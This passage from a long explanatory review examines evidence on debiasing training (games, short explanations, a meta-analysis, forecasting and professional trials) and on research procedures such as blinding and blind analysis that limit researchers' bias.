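The measures differ in quality. One scores how much less biased people think they are than others. They can lower that score just by admitting to more bias, which is the obvious answer after a lesson on how biased everyone is. Korteling and colleagues dismiss the anchoring results because people's answers were not very consistent across the questions (reliability was between 0.52 and 0.62). That seems too harsh, since random error in a test usually hides an effect rather than creating one, but it does make the anchoring figures imprecise.

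The lessons showed some sign of carrying over to new kinds of problem. The test had six types of question on confirmation bias, and the first game taught only three of them. Straight after the game, players had improved about equally on both sets (0.78 and 0.79). Eight weeks later, the improvement was 0.24 on the types the game had taught and 0.65 on the others. Teaching shouldn't have a more lasting effect on the types it left out, so repeated testing or uneven questions may explain part of this gap. After Morewedge and colleagues adjusted for starting scores, the difference between the two sets was not significant.

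### What made the games work better?

The games gave players feedback and practice, but they also took twice as long as the videos. Time alone doesn't explain the difference in results very well, because half the players in the first experiment played only the first of the three levels, and their overall bias fell about as much as it did for those who finished the game.

Knowing more about biases doesn't explain why the players gave less biased answers than the people who watched the video, either. Immediately after the first experiment's training, the video group was better at recognising examples of each bias and telling the biases apart, scoring 69 out of 100 compared with the players' 59. Someone who can name a bias in a story may not notice it in their own reasoning, which is a reason to doubt that a lecture on biases will do much to improve reasoning in a laboratory.

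Games also did better in most of the other trials that Korteling and colleagues reviewed, especially for confirmation bias. In several of them, a training video did not reduce this bias, while a game did. In some, people who played the game twice kept more of the benefit. However, in one of the Rhodes experiments, three games that had done better than a video in an earlier test were no better than the video after 12 weeks. In a trial by Lee and colleagues, a slideshow lecture worked about as well as a game when each was used alone. People who had both remained less biased four weeks later, while the effects of either one alone had faded.

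Feedback and practice are therefore probably worth including in training, whether or not it takes the form of a game. Without a game, a scientist could answer a set of problems, check the answers and then do more of the kind they got wrong.

### Explaining the right answer

French psychologists have tested training that is much shorter than the games. In the bat-and-ball experiments in *From bias to sound intuiting*, Boissin, Caparos and colleagues (2021) gave people a few sentences of explanation after each of two or three practice problems. The explanation showed why 10 cents can't be right, gave the correct answer and checked that the prices added up. It contained no algebra and no feedback on the participant's own answer. The control group tried the same practice problems without any explanation.

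Before and after this, everyone gave a rushed answer under mental load and then a considered one to problems with new objects and numbers. The second experiment used three explanations and had 90 participants, after the researchers excluded nine who already knew the solution. The share of correct rushed answers rose by 46 percentage points in the trained group and 6 points in the control group. For considered answers, the share rose by 47 points in the trained group and 6 points in the control group. Most of the trained people who got a problem right did so at the first attempt, as De Neys's theory predicts, but about a third of the trained group kept getting the problems wrong.

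Even some people who still got the problems wrong may have learned something. In the second experiment, trained people became much less sure of their wrong rushed answers. The gap between their confidence in those answers and in correct answers to easy versions of the problem grew from 5 points to 30, compared with 5 to 12 in the control group. De Neys's model predicts this for people who have half-learned a rule. But the first experiment found no significant change of this kind.

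Boissin and colleagues tested whether people had learned only to halve the answer that comes to mind. In their new problem, a bat and two balls cost $2.60 together, the bat costs $2 more than the two balls, and people have to work out the price of one ball. The tempting answer is 60 cents, and someone who halves it will say 30. The right answer is 15 cents, because the two balls cost 30 cents together and the bat costs $2.30. Trained people improved by 27 points on these problems and the control group by 8, so at least some of the trained people had understood the structure.

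The training did not help with other trick questions, such as what place you are in after you overtake the runner in second place (second), or how long 40 carpenters need to make 40 chairs if 4 carpenters make 4 chairs in 4 hours (also 4 hours). It also did not help with simple sums about forks and knives.

In 2022 the same group extended the method to base rates and conjunctions, with about 100 people in each experiment, and again both rushed and considered answers improved. An explanation of one problem did not help people solve the other. In all these studies the researchers invited the trained people back after two months, and between two-thirds and nine-tenths of them came. This is how often their considered answers were correct:

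| Type of problem | Before training | Just after | Two months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bat and ball | 12% | 66% | 52% |
| Base rates | 53% | 87% | 81% |
| Conjunctions | 5% | 63% | 34% |

People had kept about four-fifths of their improvement on base rates, almost three-quarters on the bat and ball and half on conjunctions. Their rushed answers also remained better than before the training. Nobody retested the control groups, so practice could explain some of the lasting improvement, but those groups had improved so little in the original sessions that it can't explain much. When the researchers gave the explanations again, people returned to roughly the level they had reached after the first lesson, but no higher. A short reminder every few months might be enough to maintain the skill, but repeating the same lesson probably wouldn't help people who hadn't learned from it the first time.

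Franiatte and colleagues taught all three kinds of problem in one session of about an hour. In the trained group, correct answers rose by 45 points when people were rushed and 33 points when they had time to think, compared with 6 points and 1 point in the control group. The participants were a little closer to scientists than most, since 92% had a university degree. About two-thirds had seen the bat-and-ball problem before, but leaving them out didn't change the conclusions. Trained people still did well on easy versions where the first answer that comes to mind is right, so they hadn't just learned to choose the opposite of what they first thought. Franiatte and colleagues tested people only straight after the lesson, so we don't know from this study how long the benefit lasted.

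### The average of 41 trials

The largest review is by Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases*. They found 54 randomised trials of training in educational settings, with 10,941 participants. Their main analysis combined 160 results from 41 of these trials. On average, trained students committed fewer biases than control groups, with an effect size of g = 0.26 (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.39).

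If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.26 puts the average trained student at about the 60th percentile of untrained students. The ends of the interval correspond to the 56th and 65th percentiles. On a ten-question test with a standard deviation of 2, the training would raise the average score by about half a question. A randomly chosen trained student would outscore a randomly chosen untrained student about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if the training had no effect.

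The interval from 0.14 to 0.39 describes the uncertainty about the average effect. A particular course could be useless or have an effect well above 0.39.

Swaryandini and colleagues rated every trial as having an unclear or high risk of bias. Bias here means flaws in how a trial was run or reported, such as researchers being able to foresee which group the next student would join, or reporting only some of their measures. An unclear rating may mean only that the published report left out the details. Because no trial was rated low risk, nobody can check whether better-run trials found smaller effects. The review also found some risk of publication bias, which would make the estimate of 0.26 too high.

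### Why single trials report more

The effect on rushed answers is about 1.55, calculated from the scores that Franiatte and colleagues report and adjusted for the trained group's slightly higher starting point. That is six times the pooled average. Several things could explain the difference, and the most important is probably how closely the test resembled the lesson.

The bat-and-ball experiments show most clearly how much the measured benefit of training depends on the test. Trained people improved by 41 points more than the control group on considered answers to problems with the same structure as the lesson, and by 20 points more on the version with two balls, but they did not improve reliably more on other trick questions. The course would look highly effective if only the first result were reported, and worthless if the test had included only unfamiliar puzzles. The pooled figure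 includes many tests, some of which probably required students to do more than solve the same problem with new numbers.

Researchers also choose which bias to teach. Scores can improve greatly on a problem that almost everyone gets wrong but that a few sentences can explain. Before training, only 5% of considered answers to the conjunction problems were correct, so scores had far more room to rise than to fall. There is no such quick solution for framing or overconfidence, and Aczel and colleagues found no significant improvement when they taught both.

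Selective publication can inflate these effects, as it does published correlations. If the true effect is 0.26 and trials have 50 people in each group, about a quarter of the trials will reach significance, and the average effect in those trials will be 0.51, about twice the true figure. A trial needs about 230 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.26. The trials in the review averaged about 200 people in total.

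Selection can't explain the French results, because improvements of more than 40 points in repeated experiments are much too large to be luck. Selection better explains the trials with moderate effects and small groups, and why people remember the trials that worked. It may also have raised the pooled average, since reviewers can combine only the trials they find.

### Which biases are easiest to reduce?

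Swaryandini and colleagues name representativeness as a bias that seemed hard to overcome, but it was the bias that fell most in the experiments by Morewedge and colleagues. Representativeness covers several different mistakes, including base-rate neglect, the conjunction fallacy and ignoring sample size. The second game taught explicit rules for some of them, such as that two events together can't be more likely than one of them alone, and its test used questions to which those rules applied. A course that only warned students not to judge by resemblance would probably do less. In a single trial, Lee and colleagues reduced three forms of the bias but not the gambler's fallacy, so the label is too broad to predict whether training will work.

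A more useful distinction is whether a mistake has a short, definite correction. People got better at checking the size of a sample or the size of the groups after games, group discussions and a few sentences of explanation. This is encouraging for scientists, who use these checks all the time, though many will have learned them already and may have less to gain.

The evidence on confirmation bias is less reassuring. Games reduced it in several trials, and one of the rules they taught was to keep everything else constant when testing a suspected cause. But the questions were mostly Wason-style puzzles about how to test a hypothesis, and the participants, unlike Mahoney's reviewers, had no reason to want a particular answer. The trials didn't test whether someone who learns to look for counterexamples to a rule about numbers might still be too lenient with a paper that supports their own theory.

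It is also unclear how many biases a course should cover. Noetel's group, which produced the review by Swaryandini and colleagues, favours breadth. Training on a range of biases helped most, according to the University of Queensland's *Change my mind* (2025). If this finding comes from comparing different trials, participants were not randomly assigned to broad or narrow courses, and the broader courses may also have been longer or better taught. Aczel and colleagues covered ten biases in one session and achieved little, while the French researchers covered one at a time and achieved a lot, but only on that bias. A broad course probably needs enough time for students to practise each rule, as they did for a semester in Bishop's classes.

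### Months later, on a different problem

Scientists need training that lasts and that works on problems that aren't labelled as tests of reasoning. Korteling and colleagues searched for trials that had tested for either quality. Of the 52 distinct articles they found, only 12 were suitable. All 12 had tested people at least two weeks after the training. Eleven used games or videos, mostly on the six biases that interested the intelligence services, and the longest delay before testing was 12 weeks. Most found that some of the benefit remained.

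Korteling and colleagues counted training as transferring only if people behaved differently in a realistic setting, on a different kind of problem, while unaware that anyone was testing what they had learned. Only one of the 12 tested this, by giving trained students a business case without telling them that it was part of the study. The definition excluded six articles that had tested people only on similar questions. The review also left out Fong and Nisbett's experiment, because it measured statistical reasoning in general and not a named bias. With a looser definition, the review would have found more evidence, but that evidence would matter less to someone planning an experiment.

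Korteling and colleagues conclude that there is too little evidence to say that such training substantially improves decisions in real life. They suspect that people often learn a trick for one kind of task and go on thinking as before. The bat-and-ball results partly fit this, because people gained nothing on other puzzles, though they understood the problem well enough to solve a harder version. Korteling and colleagues suggest following people for at least a year, which none of the trials they found had done. Bishop's follow-up lasted 16 months but had no random assignment, so it can't take the place of a randomised trial of that length.

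## Training tested on professionals and real decisions

Only one trial in the review by Korteling and colleagues tested trained people without their knowledge, and it used a business case. Other evidence on whether training carries over to real decisions comes from a forecasting tournament that covered hundreds of real events, and from two 2025 trials with government risk analysts and software architects.

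### An unannounced business case

In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) tested 290 graduate students at HEC Paris, a French business school. The school offered students in three programmes a free session with the game about the missing neighbour. Nearly all volunteered, and they played for 80 to 100 minutes.

In the same few weeks, the students worked through a business case in one of their regular classes. The case wasn't on the syllabus, different staff ran it, and nobody told the students it was connected to the game. Because students had booked sessions on different dates, 182 had already played the game when they got the case and 108 had not.

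The case resembles the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after a launch in cold weather. Each student runs a motor racing team and must decide whether to race or withdraw. Withdrawing has a large, certain cost. The engine has failed several times before, and racing looks better unless it is likely to fail again. Two graphs, drawn to different scales, show the temperatures in races where the engine failed and in races where it didn't.

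The first graph shows no clear pattern by itself. Suppose the engine failed four times below 18°C and three times above, which is weak evidence that cold matters. If all 17 races without a failure took place above 18°C, however, then the engine failed in all four cold races but only three of the 20 warm ones, so the team should withdraw on a cold day. A student who already leans towards racing may stop at the first graph.

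Of the students who had not yet played the game, 72.2% chose to race, compared with 58.8% of those who had. The relative reduction is

(72.2 − 58.8) ÷ 72.2 = 0.19

so trained students were 19% less likely to make the wrong choice. Some copies of the article say 29%, and Sellier, Morewedge and Scopelliti (2024), in *Rewiring decision-making*, repeat that figure, but it doesn't match the percentages. The abstract of *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* on the website of the Association for Psychological Science, which publishes the journal, gives 19%. In absolute terms the difference is 13 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 25. If training caused it, about one trained student in seven or eight decided differently as a result.

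The students chose their own training dates, so the better decision-makers may have signed up earlier. Trained students scored slightly higher on the Cognitive Reflection Test (2.44 out of 3, compared with 2.18), though the game itself may have caused that. The difference in decisions remained when Sellier and colleagues controlled for reflection scores, grades and admission test scores. They also compared just the 94 students whose training fell within three days before or after the case, since people who book neighbouring dates are probably alike. Among these, 48% of the trained students chose to race, compared with 73% of the untrained. These checks make self-selection a less likely explanation, but they can't rule it out as random assignment would.

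The trial also provides little evidence about how long the benefit lasts. Fifty-seven students had played the game 43 to 52 days before the case, and 63% of them chose to race. That rate was not significantly different from the 57% among students who had played more recently, or the 72% among untrained students.

### Better reasoning or more caution?

Students also had to write down their reasons, and two people who didn't know which students had been trained counted the arguments. Trained students gave fewer arguments for racing (1.45 on average, compared with 2.07), but hardly more against it (1.23 compared with 1.08). They seem mainly to have built a weaker case for the tempting choice. But people may write down reasons they thought of only after deciding.

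The temperature was the strongest reason to withdraw, but trained students paid no more attention to it in their answers than untrained students did. This measure was crude because it also counted students who used the temperature as an argument for racing. Still, the game may have made students warier rather than better at reading the evidence, and in this case the wary choice happened to be right.

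Sellier and colleagues considered this explanation and found that trained students were less confident in their decisions, but that confidence didn't account for the difference between the groups. However, people can make a decision out of caution and still be confident in it. A better check would have been to add a second case in which the data favoured racing, just as Bishop and colleagues included good arguments in their test.

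The result is still the best evidence that an hour or two of training can change a decision that looks nothing like the lesson. But most trained students got the case wrong, and no real money or engine was at risk. Sellier and colleagues acknowledge in their 2024 article that the finding rests on a single field experiment.

### Forecasts with a score

The Good Judgment Project tested training on questions whose answers nobody yet knew. It was one of five university teams in a forecasting tournament that IARPA, the intelligence research agency, funded from 2011 to 2015. Its volunteers estimated the probability of political and economic events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 1 January 2012. They could change their estimates as often as they liked until a question closed. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar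 and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years.

The project measured accuracy with the Brier score. For a question with two possible outcomes, the score is

(p − x)² + ((1 − p) − (1 − x))² = 2(p − x)²

where p is the probability that the forecaster gave, and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible forecast scores 2. For example, one forecaster may say 90% and another 60%:

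| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.02 | 1.62 |
| 60% | 0.32 | 0.72 |

The bolder forecaster does better if the event happens and much worse if it doesn't. On average, exaggerating makes the score worse. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.42 if they say 70%. If they say 90%, they can expect 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 1.62 = 0.50, the same score as answering 50% every time.

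### Less than an hour of training

In the first year, the project randomly assigned forecasters to lessons in probability, lessons in imagining different scenarios, or no lessons. Each course took about 45 minutes, and later versions took no more than an hour. Forecasters could reread the material during the tournament.

The probability lessons taught people to start from a comparison class, a set of similar past cases. If 20% of comparable prime ministers left office within a similar period, a forecaster would start near 20% and adjust for what was unusual about Berlusconi's position. The lessons also recommended averaging estimates from polls, experts and statistical models, and warned against overconfidence, confirmation bias and base-rate neglect.

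Among people who forecast alone, those who took the probability lessons had Brier scores 10% better than untrained people in the first year, 12% better in the second, 6% in the third and 7% in the fourth. The usual summary is 6 to 11%. The scenario lessons improved scores by 11% in the first year. A 10% gain takes a typical score from 0.40 to 0.36, which is equivalent to always giving 58% instead of 55% to the outcome that then occurred.

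The yearly gains from the probability lessons range from about 0.3 to 0.6 standard deviations, more than the average of 0.26 that Swaryandini and colleagues found for classroom trials. But each forecaster's score is an average over dozens of questions. Averaging makes people's scores more alike, which shrinks the standard deviation and makes the gain look bigger by this measure.

The untrained group had no lesson, so part of the gain may have come from the encouragement of getting one. Consistent with this, the first-year analysis of people working alone found no difference in accuracy between those taught about probability and those taught about scenarios. But Mellers and colleagues, who also included people working in other conditions, found that the probability lessons worked better. Encouragement is also unlikely to explain a benefit that lasted for months.

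In the fourth year, trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which principles they had used. Their forecasts tended to be more accurate when they had used a comparison class. The training also covered political science, such as the influence of international institutions, but using those lessons was not linked to greater accuracy. Forecasters chose when to use each principle, and perhaps used comparison classes when a good one was available, so this is only weak evidence about which part of the training worked.

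### Teams, practice and ability

The project also randomly assigned some people to work in teams, who shared information and criticised one another's reasoning on a website. These were the average Brier scores in the second year, for questions that stayed open for at least a month:

| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
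| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In teams, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| In teams, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Untrained people in teams did better than trained people working alone. In the last week, working in a team improved untrained people's scores by 0.10, while training improved the scores of people working alone by 0.02. Team members also had lessons in how to criticise and explain forecasts, so the difference isn't due to conversation alone. But the result fits Dunbar's recordings of laboratory meetings, where colleagues supplied explanations that the presenter had missed.

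The superforecasters were the best 2% from the first year, and the project put them in teams together. Their scores were by far the best, but the project chose them for their accuracy, so their results don't show what training or teamwork does for anyone else. Mellers and colleagues saw no regression toward the mean among them in the second year, and took this as evidence that forecasting depends partly on skill. But some of them had probably been lucky in the first year, and working with other excellent forecasters may have offset the drop expected when that luck didn't repeat.

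The effect of practice is harder to assess. People who made more forecasts per question were more accurate, but they may have been more interested, and people who keep updating a forecast can also use later news. Taking part in an earlier year made no significant difference to accuracy.

Ability, measured by a combined score from tests of reflection, numeracy and pattern-finding, also predicted accuracy in all four years. In an analysis that included training, practice, ability and motivation, training explained the most, but all four together explained only 10 to 20% of the differences in accuracy between people. After the first year, there was no sign that the benefit of training depended on ability.

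The forecasting project is stronger evidence than the business case because it assigned people at random, repeated the experiment and scored them on real events. About two-thirds of the volunteers also had some postgraduate education. But forecasters knew they were being scored, and they eventually learned whether they were right. A scientist may wait years to learn whether a theory is true, and nobody scores the scientist's judgments. The lessons would probably carry over best to questions that can be answered soon, such as whether an experiment will work.

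### National risk analysts

Two trials published in 2025 tested training on people with years of experience, and their results seem to conflict on whether experience protects people from bias. In *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025) studied 71 analysts who assess dangers such as floods, terrorism and nuclear accidents for a European government. They made up more than half of the people who do this work in their country, which the researchers agreed not to name. The comparison group was 118 master's students in related subjects.

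Everyone solved problems about testing hypotheses, some of them like Wason's cards. In another kind, a cook makes three changes to a cake recipe, including replacing sugar with honey, and the cake turns out well. To find out whether the honey was responsible, the cook should go back to sugar and keep the other two changes. Half of the test used everyday topics like this, and the other half used similar problems about national risks.

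The analysts gave fewer biased answers than the students. Heerma van Voss and colleagues had expected this for problems about risk, but it was equally true of everyday problems. Age, education and previous knowledge of cognitive biases didn't account for the difference. But the government may have picked analysts who were already careful thinkers, and the study can't separate that from the effect of nearly 19 years of work.

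Participants then had about 40 minutes of training. They heard a 15-minute lecture on biases and worked through the same motor racing case as a group, this time as a lesson rather than a test. On another version of the questionnaire afterwards, both groups gave fewer biased answers, improving by an average of roughly a third of a standard deviation. Analysts improved about as much as students, although they had started with less bias.

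Every participant had the training, so this improvement could have come partly or entirely from practice with the questions. The analysts took the second test straight after the lesson and still gave biased answers to more than a third of the questions. The trial is good evidence that these experts had some of the bias, but it only weakly supports the claim that training removes it.

The analysts and students also both rated themselves as less biased than the average person. Those who rated themselves least biased showed no more or less bias on the problems than the others. Scientists' impressions of their own bias are probably a poor guide to whether they need training.

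### Software architects

*Debiasing Architectural Decision-Making* (Borowa, Rebouças de Almeida and Wiese, 2025) tested people on their own work. Software architects decide how the main parts of a system fit together, and these choices are often expensive to reverse. The researchers recruited eight pairs of working practitioners and eight pairs of students. Each pair had built a system together, the students for a university course.

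1. Both members of a pair explained their system to a researcher and drew a diagram of it.
2. One member, chosen at random, attended a workshop of about an hour while the other took a break. The workshop taught people to list several solutions to a problem and to name at least one drawback and one risk of each.
3. After a further break, each member separately thought aloud for up to 30 minutes about how to improve the system.
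4. A researcher classified every argument in the transcripts as biased or not, without knowing who had attended the workshop, and another checked the results.

Without the workshop, 50% of a typical participant's arguments were biased, compared with 23% after it. Signs of anchoring and unfounded optimism fell significantly. Confirmation bias, the bias that matters most for defending your own work, also fell, but not significantly.

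Borowa and colleagues conclude that practitioners were more biased than students, perhaps because they were attached to systems they had spent years on, and that the workshop helped them more. Their own tables support a different reading:

| | Practitioners | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of bias per person, without workshop | 15.8 | 5.3 |
| Signs of bias per person, after workshop | 9.8 | 2.9 |
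| Share of arguments that were biased, without workshop | 51% | 49% |
| Share of arguments that were biased, after workshop | 28% | 18% |

Practitioners without the workshop showed three times as many signs of bias as students, but they also made almost three times as many arguments, so nearly the same share of each group's arguments was biased. By that measure, the workshop helped the students at least as much as it helped the practitioners.

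The counts also depend heavily on a few people. In one pair of practitioners, the untrained member showed 50 signs of bias and the trained one showed 16. That difference accounts for half of the total reduction in the experiment. In another pair, the trained member did much worse, showing 23 signs to the untrained member's 6.

A bigger limitation is that nobody judged whether the proposed systems were any good. The researchers counted a statement as anchored if someone recommended a solution without giving reasons or considering alternatives, and the workshop had taught people to consider alternatives aloud. Trained participants may therefore have learned to discuss their designs more carefully without producing better ones.

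The two trials conflict less than they appear to. Experienced analysts did better than students on puzzles they had no stake in, while experienced architects did no better or worse than students when discussing systems they had built. This fits the earlier evidence that expertise improves scientists' reasoning skills more than it affects when they use those skills. The conclusion is tentative because the trials used different tests and most of the software students already had some industry experience.

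### Courses for scientists

"Sense and Sensibility and Science" is a course at the University of California, Berkeley, that teaches students to use scientific habits of thought in everyday decisions. Several professors, including the physicist and Nobel laureate Saul Perlmutter, started it around 2013. The UCLA Faculty Association's *Balanced Approach* (2026) quotes a *San Francisco Chronicle* report that other universities, including Harvard and Chicago, now teach it. The course combines philosophy with behavioural science and encourages students to look past their biases and accept that they may be wrong. In *A Novel Approach to Science and Society*, an interview by Kiran, Qian and Krishnapura (2022), Perlmutter and two fellow teachers discuss how these habits of thought can help students deal with public controversies.

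Yin (2022) argues in *Teaching Scientific Reasoning and Data Science* that most data science courses do nothing about the tendency to mistake noise for a signal, and that statistics and computing often make it worse. For example, someone who checks 20 unrelated measures at the 5% level has a 64% chance of finding at least one significant result even if none of the effects is real, and a computer can check thousands of measures.

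The course is popular, but no published study seems to compare its students with similar students who took something else. It may well work, since its content overlaps with that of Bishop's critical thinking classes, but it covers more material and so may leave less time for practice.

Changes to ordinary science teaching have been tested more directly. In many introductory laboratory courses, students follow instructions to confirm a result already in the textbook. ScienceBlog's *How to improve students' critical thinking about scientific evidence* describes how researchers at Stanford and the University of British Columbia instead had physics students compare their data with a prediction, decide for themselves how to improve the experiment, and try again. These students proposed improvements to their methods far more often than the previous year's class, which had done traditional experiments,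 and they still did so in a later course.

This comparison has a control group and measures what students did in a real laboratory, so it is more relevant to research than a test of puzzles. But the students weren't assigned at random, and classes can differ from one year to the next. The experiments also had known answers, so the teachers could tell which improvements were sensible.

Research ethics training sometimes teaches reasoning as well as rules. Michael Mumford and colleagues at the University of Oklahoma developed a course that teaches researchers to question their own judgement, examine their motives, predict the consequences of their actions and ask others for help. These habits would also help against motivated reasoning. In 2008 they reported that 59 doctoral students made more ethical choices in written scenarios after the course than before it, and that the improvement lasted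 until a later test. The study had no untrained group for comparison, and choosing well in a scenario is easier than giving up a convenient result in your own research.

### Rationality workshops

The Center for Applied Rationality, a non-profit in Berkeley, has run multi-day workshops for people who want to think and plan better. It grew out of the community around the website LessWrong, where Kaj Sotala published his summary of Stanovich's scheme.

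The workshops teach techniques more than facts about biases. In one, people imagine that their plan has failed, ask what went wrong, and change the plan to prevent it. In another, two people who disagree look for an underlying claim that both their views depend on. People also practise tying an action to a trigger. For example, a scientist could decide to recheck the controls whenever an experiment gives the result they hoped for. That addresses the weakness of Mahoney's reviewers, who had the skill to find an error but mostly used it on results they disliked.

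In 2015 the organisation published a survey in which participants answered questions before a workshop and again about a year later. Many rated their lives and habits more favourably the second time, including their satisfaction with life. But the survey had no comparison group and relied mostly on self-reports. Regression toward the mean could explain some of the improvement, if people sign up when things are going unusually badly. Participants had also spent several days and often a lot of money on the workshop, which gave them a motive to believe it was worthwhile. The survey is therefore weak evidence that the workshops make people happier, and almost no evidence about whether they improve reasoning.

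### Does training improve later research?

No published trial seems to have trained randomly chosen scientists to reason better and then compared the quality of their later research with that of untrained scientists. The closest evidence comes from studies of students' laboratory work, forecasts and a business case.

Such a trial would be difficult to run. One way to measure quality would be to repeat the scientists' experiments. Suppose that 55% of the untrained group's findings hold up, as in the large set of replications by Tyner and colleagues, and that training raises this to 65%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the organisers would have to repeat about 370 findings from each group, or about 740 in total, compared with the 274 claims that Tyner and colleagues covered.

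Having experts rate the papers without knowing who had been trained would be cheaper, but one expert's rating is unreliable. If reviewers agreed as little as Mahoney's did about the quality of the methods (0.03), the trial would need about 32 reviewers per paper for the average rating to reach a reliability of even 0.5. If their agreement were 0.3, two or three would be enough.

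## Research procedures and habits that limit bias

To test whether training improves scientists' research, someone would have to repeat hundreds of their experiments. Research procedures are easier to test because researchers can compare published studies that used a procedure with studies that didn't. Procedures also protect results even when a scientist wants a particular outcome. For example, a scientist who doesn't know which mice got a drug can't favour those mice when she records their behaviour.

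### Blinding

The guideline *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* traces blinding to Benjamin Franklin, who blindfolded people so that they wouldn't know when he was applying mesmerism, a fashionable healing technique. For a modern experiment with a drug and 20 mice, Born recommends these steps:

1. A colleague outside the experiment assigns the mice to two groups at random and keeps the list.
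2. The scientist fills ten syringes with the drug and ten with salt water, and puts them in separate beakers.
3. The colleague labels each syringe with the number of a mouse and mixes all 20 together.
4. The scientist injects the mice and records their behaviour by number.
5. For the analysis, the colleague reveals which mice belong to group 1 and which to group 2, but not which group got the drug.
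6. The colleague reveals that only after the analysis is complete.

Blinding takes a colleague's time and some care. It can also fail, for example if the drug makes mice visibly sleepy. Surgeons and psychotherapists can't be blind to the treatment they give, but someone else who doesn't know which treatment was given can often judge the outcome.

Experiments have shown that expectations change what people observe. Born describes one in which 157 veterinary students watched two videos of pigs and counted friendly and hostile contacts. The experimenters said that one video showed pigs bred to be sociable, but both were the same video, with one copy mirrored and slightly changed in brightness. The students counted more friendly contacts and fewer hostile ones when they believed the pigs were sociable (d = 0.62). Experienced researchers might observe more carefully, but unlike these students,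 they often have a reason to want a particular result.

Comparisons of published studies suggest that expectations bias researchers' observations too. Ants usually tolerate members of their own colony and attack strangers, so scientists who study how ants recognise nestmates expect little aggression between nestmates. Aggression can be hard to identify, because an ant opens its jaws both to threaten an intruder and to ask for food. *Confirmation Bias in Studies of Nestmate Recognition* (van Wilgenburg and Elgar, 2013) reviewed 79 such experiments, and only 23 (29%) were reported as blind, meaning that the observers didn't know which colony the ants came from. Among the experiments with usable information, 11 of the 15 blind ones (73%) reported aggression between nestmates, compared with 9 of the 42 others (21%). The measured difference between aggression toward strangers and aggression toward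 nestmates was half as large in blind experiments (d = 1.38, compared with 2.76).

Part of that gap may come from mistakes by the blind observers. Someone who doesn't know where the ants come from has less information for deciding whether open jaws are a threat. Random mistakes would make the two kinds of encounter look more alike and so reduce d. But even then, the unblinded observers would have been partly recording what they already knew, which the experiment was supposed to measure independently.

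Holman, Head and colleagues (2015), in *Evidence of Experimental Bias in the Life Sciences*, compared blind experiments across evolutionary biology with similar unblinded ones, extracting the effect sizes without knowing which experiments were blind. In 53 of 83 pairs (63%), the unblinded experiment found the larger effect. On average the unblinded effects were about 27% larger, but this estimate is imprecise. The difference in standardized effect size (g) was 0.29, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.025 to 0.55.

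Holman and colleagues also used software to search life-science papers. In an analysis of 12,710 papers, those without blinding had a higher share of significant results. They reported a difference of 1.2 extra significant results per paper, but they seem to have misread their own model. Its coefficient of 0.12 is in log odds, which corresponds to about 2 percentage points, or 0.2 extra significant results in a typical paper with ten results. A second analysis, of exact p-values, found no clear difference. The matched pairs are therefore the better evidence, although laboratories that use blinding may also be more careful in other ways.

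*Experimental Design and Data Analysis Issues Contribute to Inconsistent Results*, a paper on nerve connections in the disease ALS, describes an assessor who measured the same material twice, once with the labels visible and once with them hidden. The assessor found statistically significant differences between the diseased and healthy groups only when the labels were visible. But the raw measurements were similar both times, and a small change can push a result across the threshold for significance.

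### Why clinical trials disagree about blinding

Medicine has the most evidence on blinding. The cleanest comparisons come from trials in which two people assessed the same patients and only one of them knew which treatment each patient had received. Born cites three reviews of such trials by Asbjørn Hróbjartsson and colleagues, which found that the unblinded assessors exaggerated the benefit of treatment by 68% for ratings on a scale, 36% for yes-or-no outcomes and 27% for the time until an event. Some other medical evidence suggests that blinding makes no difference.

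Hróbjartsson was also the senior author of a much larger study that found no such effect. Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*, compared blinded with unblinded trials of similar treatments, using 1,153 trials in all. Their measure was

ratio = odds ratio in unblinded trials ÷ odds ratio in blinded trials

An odds ratio of 0.70 means that the treatment reduces the odds of a bad outcome by 30%. If unblinded trials exaggerate the benefit, dividing their odds ratio by that of blinded trials will give a number below 1. When trials with unblinded and blinded observers were compared on subjective outcomes, this number was 1.01 (interval 0.86 to 1.18). *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* likewise reports a ratio of 1.00 for assessors of drug side effects.

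These larger studies compare different trials, which may also differ in their patients, doses and quality. Moustgaard and colleagues had to classify many trials from incomplete reports, and they recommend that researchers keep using blinding. *The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 47 studies of the question and separately pooled comparisons made within the same trial. For yes-or-no outcomes, the odds ratio from unblinded assessors was 0.86 times the one from blinded assessors. If blinded assessors found an odds ratio of 0.70, unblinded ones would find about 0.60, so a 30% reduction in the odds would look like a 40% reduction.

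A ratio of 0.86 is at the edge of the interval that Moustgaard and colleagues found, so both results could be right, but only barely. The comparisons within trials deserve more weight because the patients are the same. But researchers may use two assessors mainly when they already fear bias, so exaggerations as large as 68% are probably not typical.

Despite this evidence, many researchers don't use blinding. A survey of 2,145 papers on animal models of neurological diseases, cited by Born, found that only 21% reported blind assessment of the outcome.

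### Blind analysis

A scientist can bias a result by how she analyses the data, even if the data are sound. *Introduction to Statistical Issues in Particle Physics* describes a common way this happens. If a result disagrees with the accepted value, the experimenters look for errors and correct them until it agrees, and then stop looking.

Suppose a physicist measures a half-life that textbooks give as 50 minutes. In a blind analysis, a colleague adds a secret number, say 7, to every reading before the physicist sees it.

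| Run | True reading (minutes) | Reading with the hidden offset | Fault noted in the logbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 46 | 53 | Timer started late |
| B | 51 | 58 | None |
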